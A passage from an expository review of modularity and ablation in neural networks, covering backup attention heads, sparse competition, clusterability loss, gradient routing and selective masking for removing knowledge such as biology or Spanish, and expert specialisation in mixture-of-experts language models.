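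A dissociation can also depend on the combination of training data and damage method, even when the network's architecture stays the same. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tried to reproduce a model of patients who have lost knowledge about living things. With one set of training items, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than that of man-made objects. With another set, cutting connections impaired the naming of man-made objects more. Guest and colleagues traced the difference to statistical properties of the items, including how many features each category had. In a second model, every kind of damage they tried except scaling down the weights had equivalent effects.

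Chater concludes that a double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can count against a theory if no model of that type can reproduce it. Ramminger and colleagues add that damage to one part of a system can disrupt a function without showing that the function is located there. For language models, a damage matrix is therefore more useful for comparing specific accounts of how a network works than for counting its modules.

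### Does emergent specialisation make ablation messy?

Developmental theorists say that brain areas that lose the competition for a function keep some ability to perform it. If the same is true of network components, removing the winning component should leave part of the function behind. GPT-2's backup heads fit this prediction well. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads copy names in other kinds of text, so the heads already have the ability. The backup heads also begin to copy names in this task when they receive the residual stream from the point where the main heads normally read it.

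Rushing and Nanda offer a possible explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer improves on the current prediction, and several heads can do the same job. The first head to do it may also signal that the job is done, which stops the later ones. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. By inference, this resembles update competition, except that it happens within a single run of the model rather than over the course of training.

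However, update competition alone doesn't predict immediate repair. In the two-route example, B can contribute more than 0.2 only once training resumes. Immediate repair also requires a spare ability that is suppressed in the intact model, which either output competition or counterweights can produce.

We should not expect every specialised component to have a backup. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that other components do not compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, perhaps because the model needs these heads on almost every prompt. Some small networks develop two induction heads, but even these seem to handle different kinds of text.

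Thomas and Richardson's simulation is the only direct comparison here between emergent and pre-specified components. It partly supports the prediction, since damage to the direct route harmed every type of verb in the emergent network but mainly regular verbs in the pre-specified one. But the emergent network recovered completely only when it had plenty of hidden units. With 20 units, its recovery was slow and incomplete, even though its specialisation was also emergent. Spare capacity may therefore matter as much as how the specialisation arose.

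The evidence from language models is less direct, because none of the experiments compared emergent components with ones whose roles were assigned in advance. The name-mover heads, the erasure neurons and the counterweights all formed during ordinary training. These results show that a network can compensate for losing an emergent component, but a component with an assigned role might also acquire backups if the rest of the network were free to learn the same function.

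## Can training make components easier to locate and remove?

Nothing in ordinary training favours keeping a function in one place. Researchers therefore have to search for the components that perform it, and when they remove those components, others may compensate. Several training methods are designed to avoid this problem by giving the network more structure from the start. Some fix the boundaries of the components but not their roles, while others also determine which data each component learns from.

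| Method | What training imposes | What can still emerge |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse competition | Groups of neurons, with one group active per input | Which inputs each group handles |
| Clusterability loss | Weak connections between groups | Whether the groups do different things |
| Gradient routing | Which data can change which weights | How those weights carry out the function |
| Weight sparsity | A small number of non-zero weights | Where each function forms |
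| Mixture of experts | Separate experts, with a few active per token | Which tokens each expert receives |

### One active module per image

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide the neurons of a layer into modules that compete for each image. The network first computes each module's *activation energy*,

Eₖ = √(sum of the squared activities of the neurons in module k).

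The network keeps the module with the highest energy active and sets all the others to zero. A module with activities of 3 and 4 has an energy of 5, so it is chosen over one with activities of 4 and 1, whose energy is about 4.1. The original mixture of experts needed a separate gate to choose between experts, but here the choice depends on the modules' own activity. Only the chosen module learns from the classification error, because the others don't contribute to the answer.

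This kind of competition can collapse until one module handles almost everything, as happened in the face network when its gate learned too fast. Rossigneux and Haroun prevent this with a second loss. They convert the energies into probabilities, using the formula that turned the gate's scores into weights in the original mixture of experts. They then compute the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when the choice is sharp:

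routing loss = average entropy of the choices − entropy of the average choice.

The first term falls as the choice for each image becomes sharper. The second rewards the network for using all the modules equally across a batch of images. This invented example has two modules and two images, and gives the probability of choosing the first module:

| Image 1 | Image 2 | Average entropy | Entropy of average | Routing loss |
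|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.37 |

The routing loss falls only when the choices are both sharp and different. Training adds 0.1 times this loss to the classification loss. The routing loss doesn't use the images' labels, so it doesn't assign dogs or vehicles to particular modules.

In the simplest version, all modules have the same number of neurons. The main results use a version in which modules compete for neurons. The neurons are arranged around an imaginary ring, and each module has a fixed centre and a learned width. A neuron belongs mostly to the modules whose centres are nearby, and its memberships add up to 1. Neighbouring modules therefore share some neurons to different degrees, which makes their boundaries less distinct than those of equal blocks. The total width is fixed, so one module can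 grow only if others shrink.

### Did the modules specialise?

The main experiments used a small image-recognition network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons after its convolutional layers. Rossigneux and Haroun divided the second of these layers into four modules. They compared this network with an ordinary one and with one trained using a clusterability loss, which weakens the connections between modules.

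| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-100 | Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-100 | Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clusterability loss | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sparse competition | 48.9% | 0.49 |

Mutual information measures how well an image's class predicts which module has the highest energy. It is 0 if the two are unrelated. With four equally used modules, it reaches its maximum of about 1.39 nats if images of the same class always have the same highest-energy module. The ImageNet-100 figure of 0.65 is a little under half the maximum, so in many classes the highest-energy module must vary between images.

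The figures for the ordinary network may be low partly because its specialised neurons are scattered across all four blocks. The comparison therefore suggests that sparse competition gathers related neurons into known groups, but it does not show that individual neurons become more specialised.

The groups corresponded to recognisable kinds of image. Classes from the same broad category shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. When the researchers trained separate networks with four and eight modules, 28% of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14% by chance. The eight-module network therefore tended to divide the same broad groups more finely.

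Sparse competition also kept its accuracy better than a learned router as the number of modules grew. With 16 modules, it reached 56.8% on ImageNet-100, while the router reached 51.0%. With four modules, the learnable widths raised mutual information from 0.41 to 0.64 and hardly affected accuracy. The largest networks in the study were ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, both standard small vision networks, and neither lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

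### Specialised modules that can't work alone

The most informative control used the same routing loss but kept every module active during training. Its modules also came to specialise in different classes. But it became less accurate when Rossigneux and Haroun tested it with only the winning module active, because each module had learned to rely on the others' contributions. Similarly, two routes in Thomas and Richardson's past-tense simulations failed when they had to produce answers separately after being trained to produce them together.

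When the researchers switched on all the modules in the second layer of a sparsely trained network, accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to 53.5% in one run. With competition in both the second and third layers, it fell from 59.4% to 36.2%. Still, the sparsely trained network was less affected by extra modules than the densely trained one was by missing modules.

The control shows that a module can be selective for certain classes without being able to classify them by itself. If specialists rely on one another, deleting one may also weaken those that remain.

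Rossigneux and Haroun tested removal directly on ImageNet-100. They assigned each class to the module that it selected most often, then disabled one module at a time. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Layer and training | Module's own classes | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Second, clusterability loss | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
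| Second, sparse competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third, clusterability loss | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third, sparse competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, sparse competition halved the damage to other classes but also reduced the damage to the module's own classes, so the gap between them hardly grew. The third layer gives clearer support, because removing the module did more harm to its own classes and less to the others than in the ordinary network.

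Some gap would appear even between arbitrary blocks of neurons, since the researchers paired each class with the block that responded to it most strongly. This probably explains the gaps in the ordinary network. The large gaps for the clusterability loss are hard to compare with the rest because the classes were split unevenly between modules. One module was paired with 69 of the 100 classes in the second layer, and one with 86 in the third. Under sparse competition, each module was paired with between 23 and 28. These ablations come from a single random seed, so they can't show how much the gaps vary between training runs.

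### Separating weights without separating functions

The clusterability loss imposes structural modularity and leaves the functions to training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, define clusterability as

C = sum of the squared weights inside groups ÷ sum of all squared weights.

For example, suppose two groups contain one input and one output neuron each. The two weights inside the groups are 3, and the two weights between them are 1. Then C is (3² + 3²) ÷ (3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) = 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. With k groups of equal size, randomly placed weights give a C of about 1 ÷ k.

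Ordinary training doesn't make a network much more clusterable than chance. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a clustering algorithm found two groups with a clusterability of only 0.6, where 0.5 would be random. Golechha and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that rewards higher clusterability. With this term, a small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and every component was completely divided into groups.

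But the groups did not become more specialised. On CIFAR-10, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and others were important for other classes, but groups in ordinary networks specialised in the same way. In a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, the largest model trained, groups hardly specialised in particular kinds of chemistry problem with either training method. In GPT-2 and Pythia, another small language model, a group could rarely make the right prediction by itself, whether or not the loss had separated the weights.

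The loss does not reward groups for performing different functions. Two disconnected groups could both learn to recognise trucks, so removing either one would do little harm. Golechha and colleagues also apply the loss to separate weight matrices, so information can still mix elsewhere in the network. Béna and Goodman found the same mismatch between structure and function in networks with strongly modular wiring.

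Separating the weights made circuits smaller in the CIFAR-10 network, which should make them easier to study. The modular Gemma model performed worse than the ordinary one, but in Rossigneux and Haroun's comparison, the clusterability loss lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100 and not at all on CIFAR-100.

### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Gradient routing gives the experimenter much more control. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply a mask during the backward pass so that selected examples can change only selected parts of the network. In its simplest form, the network replaces an activity a with

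m × a + (1 − m) × a fixed copy of a.

The result always equals a, so the prediction doesn't change, but the gradient can pass only through the first term. If m is 1, learning proceeds normally, and if m is 0, the example can't change the weights that produce that activity.

This should prevent the leftover ability that makes emergent components hard to remove. In the earlier two-route example, a mask that blocked route B would have made route A learn the whole task, so removing A would have left an output of 0 instead of 0.2.

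In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A new decoder given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but its output for the other digits was almost constant. Separating the digits this cleanly required both routing and a penalty that encouraged small activations. Routing was needed because an encoding learned from only half the digits normally contains enough information to reconstruct the rest.

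Language is harder to divide because one text can teach a model many things. In a model with 28 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate knowledge from children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added neurons, routed the gradients from selected words in these stories to those neurons, and later deleted the neurons. They then briefly trained the remaining network on other stories to repair general damage. The repaired model performed worse on ordinary stories, and its performance dropped further when they had routed more data.

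### When some of the data lack labels

Gradient routing is more useful when some of the unwanted data is unlabelled. If all of it were labelled, an experimenter could leave it out of training. When some labels were missing in the story experiment, gradient routing removed more knowledge than data filtering, because filtering leaves the unlabelled stories in the training set.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a process they call *absorption*. The labelled examples first create useful features in the designated neurons. These neurons also help predict similar unlabelled examples, so little error remains for other neurons to learn from. This last step is essentially update competition, although they don't use that term. Absorption did not occur in an alternative design that activated only one expert at a time, because the designated expert was inactive on unlabelled stories and so could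 not remove the error.

The method had a weakness in their largest language model, which has 700 million parameters. They directed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons was not selective by itself, because it raised the loss on general text by 1.94 nats, more than the 1.69 nats on virology text.

The difference appeared only after repair. The researchers trained the damaged model on general text for 32 steps and then retrained it on two virology examples. Loss was then 0.18 nats above its original level on virology text and 0.03 nats above it on general text. The virology loss was almost as high when they excluded the 20 routed words, so the method had also affected related words. These results are weaker evidence of localisation than a clean ablation would have been.

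### Training the rest of the network to manage alone

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Labelled target text can change only the designated weights. A sample of other text trains the rest of the network with the designated weights set to zero, so that the network learns to work without them. The remaining text, which may include unlabelled target text, trains the whole network normally.

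The researchers first tried to isolate Spanish in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish. The designated part of each layer contained one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 MLP neurons. Deleting neurons can raise the loss on Spanish by making every Spanish word less likely, even if the model can still predict which words go together. The researchers therefore adjusted each token's general probability after the deletion, and the loss remained high.

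To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the other weights, the researchers compared the model with ordinary models trained on different amounts of Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish text were unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though this is a small range from which to predict the behaviour of much larger models.

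The gradients support the idea of absorption. When the researchers removed all the masks and tested new text, Spanish mostly changed the designated weights, while English mostly changed the others. The other weights separated the two languages much less sharply.

A larger experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using the articles labelled as biology to update the designated weights. Deleting these weights removed more knowledge of biology than data filtering did at any given level of general performance. Matching an ordinary model's general performance required about 5% or 6% more training.

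Shilov and colleagues then measured how quickly the models relearned biology. They trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained without any removal. The model whose designated weights had been deleted took 350 steps. A model trained without biology articles took 325 steps, and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science took 350. By this measure, deleting the weights left no more useful traces of biology than excluding the articles from training did.

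Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a more conventional method, left many more traces of the target knowledge. RMU fine-tunes an ordinary model to push the activity produced by target text towards a random direction. The model regained its knowledge of biology after only 50 steps of retraining. The previous method's advantage over RMU may partly reflect its slightly worse general performance, since a weaker model could also relearn more slowly. Consistent with this, the later part of its relearning curve resembled that of a filtered model whose training the researchers had stopped early.

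A related method trains a separate module for each restricted subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to a large core in every MLP block. Labels determine which modules are active and which learn. A developer can later switch modules on or off to give different users different capabilities, without training a separate model for each.

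### Moving knowledge that is already there

These methods control what a network learns during pretraining, but most existing models already have their knowledge spread across many components. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move that knowledge after pretraining in mixture-of-experts language models, where a router sends each token to a few of the many experts in a layer.

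Jin and colleagues' method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer. The new experts begin as copies of existing ones that are used much more for hazardous text than for general text. Jin and colleagues weaken the originals, then continue training. Training on hazardous text updates only the new experts, while training on general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones unavailable. Two further losses encourage the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. Finally, they delete the new experts.

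Deleting the new experts mainly affected hazardous knowledge but did not remove all of it. In one model, Intern-S2, the deletion lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were almost the same after either deletion. But guessing gives 25% on WMDP-Bio, so deleting the new experts removed only about 28% of the model's advantage over guessing.

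The remaining knowledge was partly in the old experts and partly in components that the relocation had not changed. Jin and colleagues used RMU to suppress this knowledge, which lowered the score to 29.6%. The low scores in their main results therefore come from both deletion and conventional unlearning.

They also tested whether the knowledge returned after further training on ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. These are the WMDP-Bio scores for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters:

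| Treatment | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Deletion and RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Same, but with the experts reattached during further training | 32.4% | 42.8% |

In the last row, the researchers reattached the hazardous experts for the extra training and deleted them again afterwards. This let the experts absorb relevant updates, but only a developer who still has the experts can reattach them. The third row is closer to the situation of someone who downloads the public model and trains it. There, much of the lost score came back, but it stayed about 16 points below that of the model treated with RMU alone.

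The full procedure also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2% before the extra training. Jin and colleagues trace much of the loss to biology and health questions, which are closely related to the target knowledge. When they removed cybersecurity knowledge instead, the MMLU score fell by less than two points.

### Fewer weights, smaller circuits

Weight-sparse training makes functions easier to locate without assigning roles to components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) force most of a transformer's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which limits how many components a computation can involve.

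To test this, the researchers removed as much of each network as possible while keeping enough to perform a simple task. The circuits that remained in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models. The comparison is reasonably fair because the models predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the small circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

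*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that researchers can also explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models. However, it describes sparse models as keeping only some of their language ability, which suggests a considerable loss. A small circuit isn't necessarily specialised, because other tasks may depend on the same weights. Removing it could then harm those tasks, so a circuit's small size is better evidence that it is easy to locate than that it is easy to remove.

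### Are the experts in language models specialists?

Mixture-of-experts models already have separate parts. Developers use these models because they process each token with only a fraction of the network. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts in each layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one expert shared by all tokens. As in the original mixture of experts, developers don't assign experts to subjects.

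Experts do receive different mixtures of text, but this doesn't show that the model needs particular experts to process particular kinds of text. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tests this in Command A+, the largest model among the studies compared here, with 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active for each token. The researchers mapped which experts different kinds of text used and fixed the groupings before disabling any experts. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared in this causal test, which suggests that dividing a network into experts does not by itself divide its functions.

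A specialised function may still be spread across neurons in several experts. For each domain, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks the neurons within the experts and sets the top 10% in every layer to zero. In all six models tested, removing the neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4%. Removing those for mathematics reduced scores on a test of word problems to at most 1.1%. When the same number of neurons were chosen by a pruning method instead, scores stayed within five points of the original.

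These neurons are clearly necessary, but the control is weak if the pruning method chooses neurons that matter little. Ten per cent is also a large share of the network. Han and colleagues found that disabling even 5% of the neurons in an ordinary language model considerably harmed unrelated tasks, so damage to matching tasks does not by itself show that a set of neurons is specialised.

Some researchers use experts to model the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who developed the language localiser, have also proposed a *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, designed to specialise like the brain. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) disables experts to imitate aphasia, compares the resulting errors with those of patients, and retrains the model to imitate recovery. This approach assumes that experts have distinct roles in language. The result for Command A+ is a reason to test that assumption in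 each model before treating the loss of an expert as equivalent to a localised brain injury.

### Are imposed components easier to remove?

Components imposed by training are easier to locate when the experimenter chooses their roles, because no search is needed. Whether they are easier to remove depends on what training imposes. Comparisons with matched ordinary networks give little reason to think that separate wiring is enough. Separate wiring did not make the groups in Golechha and colleagues' networks more specialised. Sparse competition made removal more selective in one layer but barely did so in another, and both results came from a single run.

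The evidence for assigning data to designated weights is stronger. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the designated weights, their model relearned biology seven times more slowly than an ordinary model treated with RMU. Jin and colleagues' treated model also recovered less than the original model did after the same RMU procedure. But RMU changes an ordinary model's weights without deleting any components, so the models in these comparisons differ both in how the knowledge was stored and in how it was removed.

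A stricter experiment would train two language models on the same text, one normally and one with selective gradient masking. Researchers would use attribution and ablation to find the components most important for biology in the ordinary model. They would delete these, and delete an equally large set from the masked model, consisting of the components assigned to biology during training. They would then measure how far each model's performance fell in biology and other subjects, and how much retraining it needed to recover. If the ordinary model lost less of its biology ability or regained it with less retraining, while its performance in other subjects fell at least as much, the components assigned by masking would have been easier to remove.
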